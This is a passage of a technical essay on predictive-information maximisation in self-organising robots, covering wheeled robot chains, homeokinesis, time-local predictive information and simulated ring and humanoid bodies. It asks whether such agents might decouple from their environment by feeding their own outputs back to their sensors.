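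The one-step measure missed the structure of the touch sensor that repeated its reading from two steps earlier, and it can miss a self-made pattern in the same way. The following 16-step sequence, repeated without end, uses all four sensor values:

1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 2, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 3, 4, 4.

Every ordered pair of values, including the last value followed by the first, occurs exactly once per cycle. Any two consecutive readings therefore identify the place in the sequence, and the full predictive information is 4 bits. However, each of the four values follows a single reading equally often, so the one-step measure is zero. An agent that maximises the one-step measure would therefore settle on the simple four-step cycle instead of this sequence.

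Between the two extremes, an agent could measure how much information the last L readings give about the next L. Each reading of the four-valued sensor carries at most 2 bits, so the score can't exceed 2L bits. It also can't exceed the limit set by the available states.

| Readings counted on each side (L) | Highest score with 16 controller states | Highest score with 32 world states as well |
|---|---|---|
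| 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| 3 | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| 4 | 4 bits | 8 bits |
| 5 or more | 4 bits | 9 bits |

The world's memory raises the highest possible score only from L = 3 onwards. In general, for a sensor with n values and a controller with M states, it does so only when L · log₂ n is larger than log₂ M. A controller with 1,024 states could reach the sensor's maximum by itself up to L = 5, so the agent would need to count at least six readings on each side before the world's memory could raise the score further.

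Predictive information over longer windows soon becomes impractical to estimate by counting. With four sensor values and five readings on each side, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. A whole run in Zahedi and colleagues' experiments lasted one million controller updates, or roughly 27 simulated hours, so the robot would see each combination about once on average.

A finer sensor could restore the incentive without a longer window, but only if the agent can't use the sensor itself as memory. After their runs, Zahedi and colleagues also analysed the recorded speeds with 30 values for each of a robot's two wheels, which gives 900 combined readings and a one-step ceiling of log₂ 900, or 9.81 bits. A closed controller with 16 states could still supply only 4 of those bits, which would leave room for the world to contribute. However, a reactive robot with a write command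 for each of the 900 readings could step through all of them and reach the full 9.81 bits on its own. Zahedi and colleagues' robots used just four values per wheel while learning, so a four-state cycle would have been enough to reach the ceiling if any of them had been able to write to its own sensor.

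## Robot chains that learn to maximise predictive information

In *Higher coordination with less control*, Zahedi and colleagues trained simulated robots to maximise one-step predictive information (PI). The robots had no memory and no internal link, so they could not dream in Ay's sense. The experiments instead show which regularities the learning rule favours when a robot can influence its next sensor reading only through the world.

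### The learning rule

The controller knows its own policy π(a|s), but not the mechanisms α and β that turn a command into the next reading. Zahedi and colleagues replace both mechanisms with δ(s′|s, a), the counted estimate from the coloured-room calculation, which they call a world model. Combined with p(s), the share of the time that each reading has come up, it gives the probability of every pair of consecutive readings:

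p(s, s′) = Σ p(s) π(a|s) δ(s′|s, a),

where the sum runs over the commands a. The controller can therefore estimate its PI from three tables of numbers. Each update has four steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Count readings | The newest reading | Sensor distribution p(s) |
| Count transitions | The previous reading, the command that followed it and the newest reading | World model δ(s′\|s, a) |
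| Value the commands | Both of these tables and the current policy | A value F(s, a) for each command at each reading |
| Adjust the policy | The values, the current policy and the number of updates so far | A slightly different policy π(a\|s) |

The two counting steps are running averages. Both tables start uniform, and the starting values carry the same weight as one observation. With four possible readings, the world model first gives each a probability of 0.25. If the controller tries a command once and a certain reading follows, the estimate for that reading rises to 0.625 and the other three fall to 0.125. A second identical result raises the first estimate to 0.75. Each combination of reading and command has its own counter, so each new observation of a rarely used command still changes its estimates a lot.

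The value F(s, a) is the same one that favoured writing over turning in the coloured room. The policy then changes according to

π_new(a|s) = π(a|s) + 1/(n+1) · π(a|s) · [F(s, a) − Σ π(b|s) F(s, b)],

where n is the number of the update and the sum runs over all the commands b. The bracket compares a command's value with the average at that reading, so better-than-average commands become more likely. The factor π(a|s) in front of the bracket comes from the natural gradient, a method that measures the size of a step by how much it changes a probability distribution. By that measure, going from 0.01 to 0.02 is a much larger step than going from 0.50 to 0.51. Evolutionary game theory uses an equation of the same form, the replicator equation, for strategies whose share of a population grows when they do better than average.

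At the start, all the estimates are uniform, so every logarithm in F is log 1 = 0. All the commands therefore have the same value, and nothing drives the policy to change until the first few recorded transitions make these values differ.

The steps also shrink quickly. If a command has a probability of 0.25 and a value 0.2 above the average, its probability rises by 0.005 at the ninth update but by only 0.00005 at update 999. In a run of a million updates, nearly half of the total step size falls within the first thousand. Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that such rates cause strong changes early on and may fall towards zero too soon, so they also tried others.

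The rule also uses an approximate gradient. An exact gradient would include the effect of a policy change on how often each reading occurs. Zahedi and colleagues leave this effect out and describe it as a subject of current research. The rule could therefore miss improvements that come mainly from making some readings more common.

The rule otherwise assumes very little. Its tables can represent any probabilities, but they grow quickly with the number of readings and commands. The earlier rule in *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots*, which uses a Gaussian model, is equivalent to an older principle called homeokinesis.

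### Robots, hinges and controllers

Zahedi and colleagues modelled each robot on the Khepera I, a small round research robot with two separately driven wheels. Each robot was 10 cm across. Some ran alone, while others formed chains of three or five, joined by hinges that could bend about 50 degrees to either side. The arena was an empty, walled eight-by-eight-metre square.

Each robot sensed only the actual speeds of its wheels and commanded only their desired speeds, so it had no direct way to detect a wall or a neighbour. If a neighbour dragged it backwards, the only sign was a wheel speed that its own command would not have produced.

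The controllers sorted speeds into four bins, which amount to fast and slow in each direction. Zahedi and colleagues tried between 3 and 30 bins. They rejected three because it came too close to defining the actions "forward", "stop" and "backward" by hand, and they found that the robots coordinated less well with more than eight bins.

The experiments compared two ways of controlling a robot. In one, a single controller read and drove both wheels, so it had 4 × 4 = 16 possible joint readings, 16 possible joint commands and a policy table with 256 entries. In the other, each wheel had its own controller, with four possible readings, four possible commands and a table with 16 entries. The controllers could not communicate, even within the same robot, so they could influence each other only through the robots' bodies and the floor.

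The six set-ups combined one, three or five robots with two kinds of control. Each run lasted a million updates at ten per second, or about 27.5 simulated hours. The simulator added no noise to the motors or sensors.

Part of the design came from an earlier study by Der, Güttler and Ay, who gave a chain of five robots simple controllers with a range of parameter settings. PI was high for the settings that produced well-coordinated movement. This was a correlation across settings that the experimenters chose. The 2010 study tested whether robots that raised PI themselves would become coordinated.

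### Scores and coverage

PI rose in all six set-ups. Zahedi and colleagues report both each controller's own estimate at the end of learning and a figure for each robot that they calculated afterwards from the recorded speeds.

| Control | Robots | PI per controller, with its ceiling | PI per robot, from recorded speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller per robot | 1 | 1.66 of 4 bits | 2.60 bits |
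| One controller per robot | 3 | 0.90 of 4 bits | 1.59 bits |
| One controller per robot | 5 | 0.89 of 4 bits | 1.70 bits |
| One controller per wheel | 1 | 1.80 of 2 bits | 4.01 bits |
| One controller per wheel | 3 | 0.80 of 2 bits | 2.25 bits |
| One controller per wheel | 5 | 0.84 of 2 bits | 2.39 bits |

The per-robot figures are better for comparison, because a controller for two wheels has twice the capacity of a controller for one. They are calculated from the second half of each run with 30 bins per wheel, so their maximum is 9.81 bits. They are higher for a lone robot than for a robot in a chain, and higher when the two wheels have separate controllers than when they share one.

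The estimates may be somewhat too high. Estimating mutual information from counts tends to overstate it when there are few samples, and here there were 500,000 samples for 810,000 possible pairs of readings. The error should be largest for robots whose readings are scattered over many pairs, probably the robots in chains. If so, the lone robot's lead was larger than the estimates suggest.

Predictive information doesn't show whether the robots travelled, so Zahedi and colleagues also measured how they covered the arena. They divided the floor into 400 squares, counted how often the middle robot was in each one, and calculated the entropy of that distribution. The maximum is log₂ 400, or 8.64 bits, for a robot that spends equal time in every square. They also calculated this entropy over a short sliding window, where it is high if the robot travels a long way without turning back. A high value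 is an indirect sign of coordination, because a chain moves only when most of its robots push in the same direction.

All six set-ups eventually covered the whole arena. The chain of five with a controller for each wheel was the quickest to explore well, followed by the chain of three with the same control. The lone robot with two controllers took much longer but in the end explored about as well. Robots with a single controller for both wheels did worse throughout.

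Among the chains, set-ups with higher PI generally also had higher coverage. The lone robot was an exception, with by far the highest PI but slower exploration than the chains with separate wheel controllers. Zahedi and colleagues warn that an increase in PI does not by itself show how behaviour has changed, and that one has to watch the robots as well.

### Why simpler controllers did better

Two small controllers do better than one large one, which is odd because a shared controller can do everything that two separate ones can. Multiplying the separate controllers' probabilities gives a valid policy for both wheels. A shared controller can also coordinate the wheels, which separate controllers can do only through the body.

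Zahedi and colleagues tested whether the shared controller had failed to find a good policy. They combined the two policies that the lone robot's separate controllers had learned, gave the result to a shared controller together with the matching sensor distribution and world model, and let it learn for another million updates. The policy hardly changed, with an overall difference of about two millionths between the old table and the new one. PI per controller was double what each separate controller had reached, so about 3.6 of 4 bits. The shared controller had reached only 1.66 bits on its own.

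The good policy was therefore available to the shared controller from the start, but learning that began with a uniform policy did not reach it. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the larger space of policies contains many inferior local maxima, and that restricting the search to separate controllers removes most of them while keeping good solutions, though they have not verified this analytically. They also call the combined policy optimal for the shared controller, but the test does not establish this, because a policy that the learning rule leaves unchanged may be only a local maximum. Even so, no other policy could score more than about 0.4 bits higher.

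### Forward and backward modes

Ay and Zahedi later studied the chains again, averaging the development of predictive information over 100 runs and looking at how the robots coordinated. The chains had learned two modes, forward and backward, with short transitions between them.

In one representative controller from the chain of five robots with separate wheel control, the probability that the command had the same sign as the current reading rose from 0.5 to about 0.85. Matching signs keep the wheel turning in the same direction. The controller could not detect what the other nine were doing, but its wheel speed usually indicated which way the whole chain was moving, and pushing in that direction helped keep the chain moving.

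The modes raise PI in two ways. The chain's current direction predicts its next one well, which lowers H(S′|S), and the chain goes forward about as often as backward, which keeps H(S′) high. Direction can account for at most 1 bit of PI per wheel, and the controllers in chains reached 0.80 to 0.84 bits. Their readings may therefore have mostly predicted the chain's direction, and little about its exact speed.

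Longer chains are also harder to turn round. Each robot has two controllers, and Ay and Zahedi estimate that at least four of the six controllers in the shorter chain must switch together to turn it, and at least six of the ten in the longer one. They put the probability of this at 0.15⁴ and 0.15⁶ per update, so the chains would keep their direction with probabilities of about 99.949% and 99.999%.

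These figures are too favourable because 0.15⁴ is the chance that four particular controllers switch, and there are 15 ways to choose four controllers out of six. If the controllers act independently, the chance that at least four out of six switch is about 0.59% per update, and the chance that at least six out of ten switch is about 0.14%. The chain of three would then turn round every 17 seconds on average, compared with more than three minutes using Ay and Zahedi's figures, and the chain of five every 72 seconds, compared with more than two hours. Their conclusion that longer chains hold their direction for longer is still right, but the advantage shrinks from a factor of about 44 to about 4.

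### How the lone robot comes close to the maximum

The lone robot with separate wheel controllers used a different strategy. At every update, its wheels switched between the fast and slow readings in the same direction.

When a wheel is turning fast backward, the controller commands slow backward, slow forward or fast forward. The next reading is always slow backward, whichever command it gives, because the robot is too heavy to reach the new speed in a tenth of a second. At that reading the controller commands fast backward with a probability of 0.95, and the wheel speeds up again. In the remaining 5% of cases the wheel changes direction, which makes the robot spin if the other wheel continues as before.

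We can estimate the PI of this behaviour by assuming that a fast reading is always followed by the slow one in the same direction, and that a slow reading is followed by the fast one in the same direction 95% of the time and otherwise by the slow one in the opposite direction. All four readings come up almost equally often, so H(S′) is very nearly 2 bits. The only uncertainty is whether the wheel will change direction after a slow reading. Slow readings make up 51% of all readings and each leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so H(S′|S) is about 0.15 bits. This gives a PI of 1.85 bits, close to the 1.80 that Zahedi and colleagues measured.

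Without its occasional changes of direction, the wheel would alternate between two readings and score only 1 bit. The reversals bring in the other two readings, and because they are rare, they make the readings only slightly less predictable. If the chance of reversing were 1% instead of 5%, the score would rise to 1.96 bits.

The controller has no memory, but a wheel's current speed depends on its previous speed, which gives the robot a pattern that lasts from one reading to the next without any internal link. Sándor and Gros (2024), in *Self-organized attractoring in locomoting animals and robots*, review machines that repeatedly measure an actuator's state and set a target for its next state. They argue that self-organised movement of this kind needs a locally closed loop, which a robot can get by sensing its own actuators. Robots can use such a loop to move without maximising PI at all.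 The lone robot's controller also reads a wheel's actual speed and sets a target for it, but the robot learned which targets to set by maximising PI.

### The same controllers without hinges

Ay and Zahedi also tested how much a chain's behaviour depended on its hinges by removing them from the chain of five and leaving its ten trained controllers unchanged. The separate robots turned on the spot more often, and their paths were shorter and less smooth.

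The controllers were identical in both cases, so the hinges must have contributed to how the chain moved. Ay and Zahedi use the term "morphological computation" for such contributions from the body and surroundings. They also conclude that maximising PI adapts a robot to its world.

The test supports the first conclusion better than the second. Removing the hinges would change how five robots move under almost any controllers, trained or not. Better evidence of adaptation comes from comparing what robots learned under different conditions. The lone robot and the chains had the same learning rule, sensors and uniform starting policy, but the lone robot learned to alternate between two speeds while the chains learned to keep their direction. Zahedi and colleagues noticed that each wheel's speed in a chain did not depend only on its own controller, and the learned policies reflect this difference.

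The hinges are also hard to classify as body or environment. They are part of the body of the chain as a whole, but they connect each robot to neighbours that belong to that robot's environment. The test therefore shows that the controllers relied on the world as Ay and Zahedi define it, but it doesn't show that they relied on anything outside the chain.

### What the lone robot's score suggests about decoupling

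The ceiling derived from the causal graph applied to all of these robots, so a wheel's PI of 1.80 bits means that each reading carried at least 1.80 bits of information about the world. For the lone robot, however, most of this was probably about its own wheels.

One interpretation of the scores is that PI can favour isolation even when there is no internal link. In their later paper on external rewards, Zahedi and colleagues use the term *Umwelt* for the part of the environment that a system can affect and that affects it in turn. A neighbour on a hinge is part of a robot's *Umwelt* in this sense. The robots with such neighbours had lower PI than the robots without them, and the 2010 paper says that more robots mean more disturbance between motor and sensor. On this reading, the lone robot scored best because it interacted least with anything outside its own body.

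The amount of new information in the readings supports the same conclusion. A wheel with 1.80 bits of PI, out of a possible 2, has at most 0.20 bits per reading that the previous reading did not predict. By the calculation above, the robot's own random reversals would account for about 0.15 of these bits, leaving roughly 0.05 for walls and everything else. A wheel in the chain of three had up to 1.20 unpredicted bits per reading. Its own random choices would account for some of these, but the other five controllers could account for much of the rest.

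But this compares robots that the experimenters built differently, none of which chose to be alone. An experiment could show that PI pushes an agent towards isolation only if it let the agent choose, for instance by giving each robot in a chain a command that unhooks it. Going by the scores, a wheel controller stood to gain about 1 bit from being free of the chain, so maximising PI would favour unhooking. It is less certain that the learning rule would lead a robot to unhook, since the robot would get most of the gain only after it had unhooked and learned a new way of moving.

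The chains also show that maximising PI does not penalise all contact with an environment. The robots learned to follow the common direction of travel, which depended on their neighbours and was predictable. Without that shared direction, the motion of a wheel that other robots kept pushing around would have been much less predictable. The neighbours disturbed each robot's motion but also gave it some regularity, which the learning rule used.

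The lone robot's exploration seems to count against the idea that it was isolated from its environment, since an isolated robot might be expected to stay where it was. The lone robot had the highest PI of all, but it still came to cover the whole arena about as well as the chains eventually did.

The robot's travels may have had little to do with sensing the arena, though. Each controller received the speed of one wheel, which is much the same whether the robot drives straight ahead or spins on the spot. In both cases the wheel alternates between fast and slow, and its controller gets nearly the same PI. With a 5% chance of reversing at each slow reading, each wheel would change direction about every four seconds. If the two wheels did so independently, the robot would switch between driving and spinning about every two seconds. A robot that moves like this will eventually reach every part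 of a closed arena, even if its readings carry no information about where it is.

The strategy did depend on one part of the environment, the floor. Alternating between speeds works because a motor cannot change the speed of a whole robot in a tenth of a second. If the robot were lifted off the ground, the motors would have less mass to move, and the wheels might reach their target speeds at once. So the robot had adapted to driving on a flat surface, but any flat surface would work equally well.

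Wheel sensors can pick up much more than that. *Embodied robots driven by self-organized environmental feedback* (Kubandt, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) simulated chains of up to five two-wheeled cars joined by springy hinges. Each wheel had a single artificial neuron, which read only that wheel's angle and set its target position. The robots did not learn or maximise predictive information, and the neurons were not connected to each other. Even so, all ten wheels of a five-car chain could synchronise when the chain drove straight.

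The chain also responded to walls, slopes and boxes, although it had no dedicated sensors for them and they affected its controllers only through the wheel angles. When it hit a wall, the wheels moved differently, the forward motion broke down and the chain settled into driving backwards. It reversed on slopes that were too steep, and it pushed a loose box round in ever smaller circles until the chain slowed down and backed away.

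These results also help the case for Zahedi and colleagues' robots, because a wall that blocks a wheel should change the wheel's speed as much as its angle. The lone robot must have hit the walls many times in 27.5 hours, and its readings could have carried information about the arena at those moments. But such moments are few in an empty arena. In the open middle, a robot that senses only its wheels can detect almost nothing except the floor, whatever goal it is learning to maximise.

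## Continuous learning rules and more complex bodies

The robots in chains learned by sorting wheel speeds into a few bins and counting how often one reading followed another. Counting doesn't work for a body with many joints, because a humanoid with 17 joints and four bins per joint would have 4¹⁷, or about 17 billion, possible readings. Ay and his co-authors therefore also developed rules for continuous readings. These rules adjust the controller using the errors of a small model that predicts the next reading. They worked on much more complex bodies, and one of the test systems comes close to having an internal link.

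### Homeokinesis

The starting point was homeokinesis, a principle for self-organising robots that Der and Martius (2016) date to about two decades earlier. The name echoes homeostasis, an organism's tendency to keep its internal state steady. A robot that only tried to reduce its prediction errors could succeed by staying still, so homeokinesis adds a reason to move.

The robot predicts its next reading from the current one and observes an error ξ. It then calculates how different the current reading would have had to be for the prediction to come out right. The square of this shift is called the time-loop error. Suppose there is one sensor, and a small change in the current reading changes the next one by L times as much. The time-loop error is then

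E = ξ²/L².

A prediction error of 0.1 gives E = 0.04 if L is 0.5, but only 0.0025 if L is 2. The robot can therefore lower E by predicting better or by making its loop of sensing and acting more sensitive. A motionless robot whose readings hardly respond to anything has an L near zero, so even tiny errors make E large. Der and Martius explain in *A General Approach to Self-Organization* (2011) that minimising E couples the robot's movement with changes in its controller, so that body, neurons and synapses form one dynamical system.

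*Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots* replaced the time-loop error with PI, using the Gaussian model mentioned earlier. Zahedi and colleagues describe the resulting rule as equivalent to homeokinesis. For a single sensor, if the controller can't affect the size of the noise, it can lower ξ²/L² only by raising L, which also raises PI. Martius and colleagues found that, for their later version of PI, the equations for a single neuron also match those of homeokinesis, except for a factor that sets the step size.

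Homeokinesis, like maximising PI, doesn't require the sensor readings to come from the environment. If a robot wrote a perfectly predictable pattern into its sensor, ξ would be zero and so would the time-loop error E, the lowest value possible. Each step of the homeokinetic rule is proportional to ξ², so the robot would also stop learning at that point.

### Exact results for linear systems

*Information-driven self-organization* derived exact formulas for PI in linear systems, where every effect is proportional to its cause. For one sensor and one motor, the model is

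s_t+1 = T·s_t + V·a_t + ξ_t+1, with a_t = C·s_t.

In the equation L = T + V·C, T is the part of the reading that persists by itself, V is the effect of a command, and C is the strength of the controller's response. Learning can change only C. The controller is reactive, and the model has no separate internal link.

If the readings settle into a stable distribution, PI is −½ log₂(1 − L²), the formula derived earlier for a sensor that feeds back on itself. Suppose a joint has T = 0.5 and V = 0.4. With C = 1, L is 0.9 and PI is 1.20 bits. Raising C to 1.2 increases L to 0.98 and PI to 2.33 bits. At C = 1.25, L reaches 1, the readings no longer settle, and the formula gives no finite value. Martius and colleagues confirm that learning in the linear case eventually makes the system diverge in this way.

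With several sensors, L becomes a matrix. In the simplest case, the system's patterns of movement evolve independently and the noise is equally strong in every direction. Each pattern then adds its own term of the same form. This helps explain why the rule amplified the hidden oscillation mentioned earlier, since a pattern the body already sustains starts with an advantage. In another example, a noisy oscillator, the rule made the controller sweep through the available frequencies.

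As in the earlier feedback example, a stable system needs some noise, but the overall noise strength cancels out of the formulas. When L mixes several sensors, their relative noise strengths still matter.

The learning rules are Hebbian, meaning they change a connection according to the activity at its two ends. They are also local, so a connection needs no information from elsewhere in the network. This makes them simple and biologically plausible, but they don't separate a command's effect through the body from its effect along a wire. If a wire added 5% of each command to the sensor, V would rise from 0.4 to 0.45. With C = 1, L would then be 0.95 and PI would be 1.68 bits instead of 1.20, even though the joint moved in the same way.

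### A measure for robots that keep changing

These formulas assume that the robot has a long-run distribution of readings. A robot that keeps developing new behaviour has no such distribution, and pooling its readings over time can be misleading. Suppose a sensor reads 0 for a thousand steps and then 1 for a thousand steps. Its one-step PI over the whole period is more than 0.99 bits, even though the reading changed only once.

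Martius and colleagues therefore defined time-local predictive information, or TiPI. It covers a window that begins τ steps ago and treats the reading at the start of the window as given:

I_τ(S_t ; S_t−1) = I(S_t ; S_t−1 | S_t−τ = s_t−τ).

In effect, the calculation restarts the robot many times from the same reading, with fresh noise each time, and measures how much information S_t−1 then carries about S_t. TiPI uses only the starting reading that occurred, whereas the ordinary conditional mutual information would average over all possible starting readings.

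The next step is to make this computable. A model ψ predicts each reading from the one before, and applying it repeatedly from the start of the window gives a predicted path. The deviation δs is the actual reading minus the reading on this path. Subtracting a fixed value from a variable doesn't change its entropy, so the deviations have exactly the same TiPI as the readings. For small noise they also follow an approximately linear rule:

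δs_t ≈ L·δs_t−1 + ξ_t.

Here L is the slope of ψ at the current reading, so it changes as the robot moves. If the noise is Gaussian, then

I_τ = ½ log₂(|Σ| / |D|),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the deviations, D is that of the noise, and the bars denote determinants. The formula compares how widely the readings spread out with how much of that spread is fresh noise.

A window of one step contains only fresh noise, so TiPI is zero. Martius and colleagues used two steps, the shortest window that works. For a single sensor this gives

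I₂ = ½ log₂(1 + L²).

Longer windows add the terms L⁴, L⁶ and so on inside the bracket, and an infinite window gives back the long-run formula.

| L | Long-run PI | TiPI over two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.20 bits | 0.43 bits |
| 0.99 | 2.83 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 1 | No finite value | 0.50 bits |
| 2 | No finite value | 1.16 bits |

The incentive to strengthen a feedback link had no upper limit under long-run PI, but the short window greatly weakens it. Over two steps, strengthening the link from 0.9 to 0.999 adds only 0.07 bits of PI.

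The robot in the coloured room does even worse when it writes a fixed cycle into its sensor, because the starting reading determines all the later ones. Those readings have no entropy left to share, so the cycle's TiPI is zero, even though it had 2 bits of PI. If the robot turns instead, and gets knocked one time in ten, its two-step TiPI is about 0.31 bits. TiPI increases with the uncertainty that the first step introduces and the second step carries forward, and here that uncertainty comes from the knocks.

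This doesn't rule out dreaming altogether. If the robot wrote the next value of the cycle 70% of the time and a random value otherwise, its TiPI would be about 0.44 bits, more than it gets from turning. It would need its own source of randomness, which the controllers of Martius and colleagues lack. But under their formula for continuous readings, an agent doesn't need one. As the noise shrinks, the spread of the readings shrinks with it and the ratio of the two stays the same, so an agent almost free of outside disturbance can still have a high score.

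### What the terms of the learning rule do

The controller is a single layer of artificial neurons. Each neuron i adds up the sensor readings, weighted by connection strengths C_ij, adds a bias h_i, and squashes the total to an output between −1 and 1:

a_i = tanh(Σ C_ij s_j + h_i).

A second network learns to predict the next readings as V·a + T·s + b. It is very simple, so Martius and colleagues let it adapt quickly to whatever the robot is doing at the moment. The connection strengths and biases then change at every step by

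ΔC_ij = ε(δμ_i · δs_j − γ_i · a_i · s_j)

Δh_i = −ε · γ_i · a_i,

where ε sets the speed.

The factor δs_j is the deviation of sensor j one step ago. The rule computes δμ_i by rescaling the latest deviations by their usual spread and tracing them back through the prediction network to neuron i. The product δμ_i · δs_j strengthens connections that help small disturbances grow. If nothing counteracted it, this product would push the neurons to their limits of −1 and 1, where they no longer respond to their inputs.

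The counterweight term, γ_i · a_i · s_j, is anti-Hebbian, meaning that it weakens a connection when input and output are large and have the same sign. The factor γ_i = 2(C·δs)_i · δμ_i is usually positive. When it is, the bias moves against the neuron's current output, so a neuron that stays positive for long is pushed towards negative values. Together, the terms keep the neurons in the range where they react most strongly to changes in the readings.

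The derivation makes two simplifications. It uses only the latest deviations instead of an average over many, which makes the search erratic but ties it to what the robot is currently doing. It also drops |D| from the gradient, on the assumption that the controller doesn't affect the noise. Martius and colleagues justify this by saying that such simple controllers tend to produce predictable behaviour anyway.

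The assumption would fail for an agent that could choose between a noisy route through the world and a clean internal link, because its choice would change the noise. The rule would then not account for the gain in predictability that, in the coloured room, made writing more attractive than turning. The rule might still favour the link, but only if the link made the loop more sensitive.

### A neuron that senses its own output

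The simplest test system of Martius and colleagues is a single neuron whose sensor returns its last output plus noise:

s_t = tanh(C·s_t−1 + h) + ξ_t.

With zero bias, the reading settles near zero when C is below 1 and has two stable values, one positive and one negative, when C is above 1. Earlier studies of the same neuron kept the bias at zero and maximised long-run PI, and C settled slightly above 1. At that point the neuron's output keeps its sign for a while, which makes the readings predictable, but noise can still flip it, which makes them varied.

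The TiPI rule never settles when it can also change the bias. Suppose C stays at 1.2 and the bias starts at zero, with the reading at its positive stable value of 0.66. L is 0.68 and TiPI is 0.27 bits. The output is positive, so the rule lowers the bias, which raises L and TiPI. When the bias reaches about −0.056, L is 1, TiPI is 0.50 bits and the positive stable value disappears. The reading falls to about −0.73, where TiPI is only 0.19 bits. The rule then raises the bias until the reading jumps back, and the cycle repeats. In a simulation where C could also change, C grew from zero until it varied around 1.2, and the same switching began.

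The switching doesn't need noise. When Martius and colleagues let the noise go to zero, the system became fully deterministic and still oscillated. The neuron's sensor stream then came entirely from its own activity and parameter changes.

Whether this counts as dreaming depends on what connects the output to the sensor. Martius and colleagues present the system as an idealised sensorimotor loop in which the world carries out each command. A wheel that always reached its target speed would fit this description. A wire from the neuron's output to its input would also fit, and the learning rule would be the same, but the noiseless neuron would then be completely decoupled.

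The example shows that maximising a form of PI can sustain a varied stream without outside input. This neuron never had a working connection to its environment, so the example doesn't show that an agent would give one up.

It also shows that a controller without memory can still keep time. The bias acts as a slow clock, an example of the implicit memory a reactive agent has while it learns. Martius and colleagues write that these fast parameter changes take over the role of a recurrent network, whose neurons feed back into each other.

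### A rolling ring and a humanoid

The same mechanism moved a much more complicated body, the ARMBAND, which is a simulated ring of six rigid segments with 12 hinges and 6 sliding joints. Each joint has a sensor for its own angle or length and a single neuron that sets its target position. The neurons are not connected to each other, and the motors are too weak to pull the ring into a wheel shape, which would roll far too easily.

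Martius and colleagues found no setting that made the ring-shaped robot travel far when its connection strengths were fixed and its biases were zero. Once the biases could change fast enough, the joints began to move in coordination and the robot rolled across the floor. It climbed over obstacles or turned back at them, and it reversed at walls. The robot stopped when the experimenters switched the learning rule off and started moving again when they switched it back on.

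With T set to zero, this robot's prediction network predicted each joint's position from the last command alone. Each neuron therefore had a model of its joint much like the idealised loop above, in which the reading repeats the command. The weight of the body and contact with obstacles made the real positions differ from the commands. According to Martius and colleagues, these differences drive the interplay between the robot's movement and the learning rule. The reversals at walls show that joint sensors can carry enough information about the surroundings to change the robot's behaviour, as wheel sensors did in Kubandt and colleagues' cars.

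The HUMANOID had 17 joints and a single controller for all of them, which received the true joint angles and output target angles. Martius and colleagues put it in four situations: on flat ground, hanging from a bungee cord, attached to a high bar by its hands, and in a narrow pit. All the runs began with the same controller, which had already adapted to the bungee cord. They did three runs of 40 simulated minutes in each situation, starting the robot upright or tilted by 0.5 or 5 degrees.

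They recorded the connection strengths every second and grouped the 12 runs by similarity. Runs in the same situation fell into the same group. The pit produced the most distinctive controllers, followed by the high bar, while those from the ground and the bungee cord differed less.

This is better evidence of adaptation than removing the hinges from a trained chain of robots, because here the learned controllers themselves differed. The body, learning rule and starting parameters were the same, so the differences must have come from the situation. But a pit or a bar physically restricts the joints, much as a change to the body would. The result shows that the environment affected the readings strongly enough to shape the controller, without showing how much information the readings carried about the environment from moment to moment.

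Martius and colleagues also measured the variety of the humanoid's movements on the bungee cord. They cut the recordings into pieces and counted the independent patterns needed to explain 95% of the variation in each piece. The number was small for short pieces and larger for long ones, so the robot went through a series of fairly simple movements, some of which it repeated later. Controllers with the learning rule switched off produced less complex behaviour. The designers wanted this variety, but a robot could achieve the same variety by moving its limbs in empty air.

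### Designs tested so far

None of these studies gave the agent a choice between sensing the world and feeding its own outputs to its sensors.

| System | Sensors | Controller | Separate internal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled chains, continuous rule | Wheel speeds | One neuron per wheel | No |
| Linear models | Abstract readings | Linear response to the current reading | No |
| Single neuron | Its last output plus noise | One neuron | The whole loop could be read as one |
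| ARMBAND | 18 joint positions | One neuron per joint | No |
| HUMANOID | 17 joint angles | One layer for all joints | No |

All of these controllers are reactive and have no memory except in their changing parameters. The same is true of the controller in *Self-exploration of the stumpy robot with predictive information maximization*, where Martius, Jahn and colleagues first evaluated the algorithm in hardware, on the robot Stumpy.

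The 2013 study used only joint sensors, but Martius and colleagues say they have since integrated current, acceleration and velocity sensors. The robot builder who wrote to Ay had trouble with a current sensor and an accelerometer, because both picked up the robot's own motors. A PI-maximising robot with such sensors could raise its PI by generating these signals, though Martius and colleagues don't report whether any of theirs did.

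They left recurrent controllers to future work. The ARMBAND has run with recurrent networks, but artificial evolution selected these for rolling in a given direction, not for high PI. Twelve years later, Chen and Prokopenko still describe PI maximisation as a method that has been implemented for agents without memory and could be adapted to agents with memory.

*Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* evolved simulated creatures with memory to perform tasks. It measured a version of PI, without maximising it, over their whole "brain", including sensors, hidden elements and motors. In one task, the mutual information between sensors and motors began high and fell over roughly the first 20,000 generations, as the motors came to depend less on the current sensor readings and more on the hidden elements. Memory can therefore weaken the link between sensing and acting even when evolution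 rewards success at a task. The creatures hadn't decoupled from their environment, though, since they still had to respond to it to do well.

The wider work on homeokinesis covers many more bodies. Der and Martius's book *The Playful Machine* describes a dog-like robot that learns to jump or climb over a barrier, a snake-like robot that coils, and humanoids that wrestle. However, no abstract in Leipzig University's list of the group's publications up to 2019 reports a test of decoupling.

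One experiment in that list does separate live contact from replayed signals. Martius, Nolfi and Herrmann (2008) let two homeokinetic robots interact, then replayed the same signals to a robot with no partner to respond. Social behaviour appeared only in the live encounter. The robots were therefore sensitive to whether their surroundings reacted to them, but they had no internal link that could have replaced the partner's responses.

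## How to measure whether an agent has decoupled

One-step PI is 2 bits for both the turning disc and the internal counter described earlier, so it can't show which of the two a robot is reading. Suppose one robot films the disc, which advances one sector per step, while another faces the same kind of disc but reads its own internal counter. A measure that distinguishes these robots has to include the state of the environment.

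### Non-trivial information closure

Nils Bertschinger and colleagues introduced such a measure in 2006, and Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, later built a theory of consciousness on it. It is called non-trivial information closure, or NTIC. If S is the agent's current state (here its sensor reading), S′ its next state and E the current state of the environment, then

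NTIC = I(S′;E) − I(S′;E|S).

I(S′;E) measures how much information the environment provides about the next reading, and I(S′;E|S) measures how much it adds once the current reading is known.

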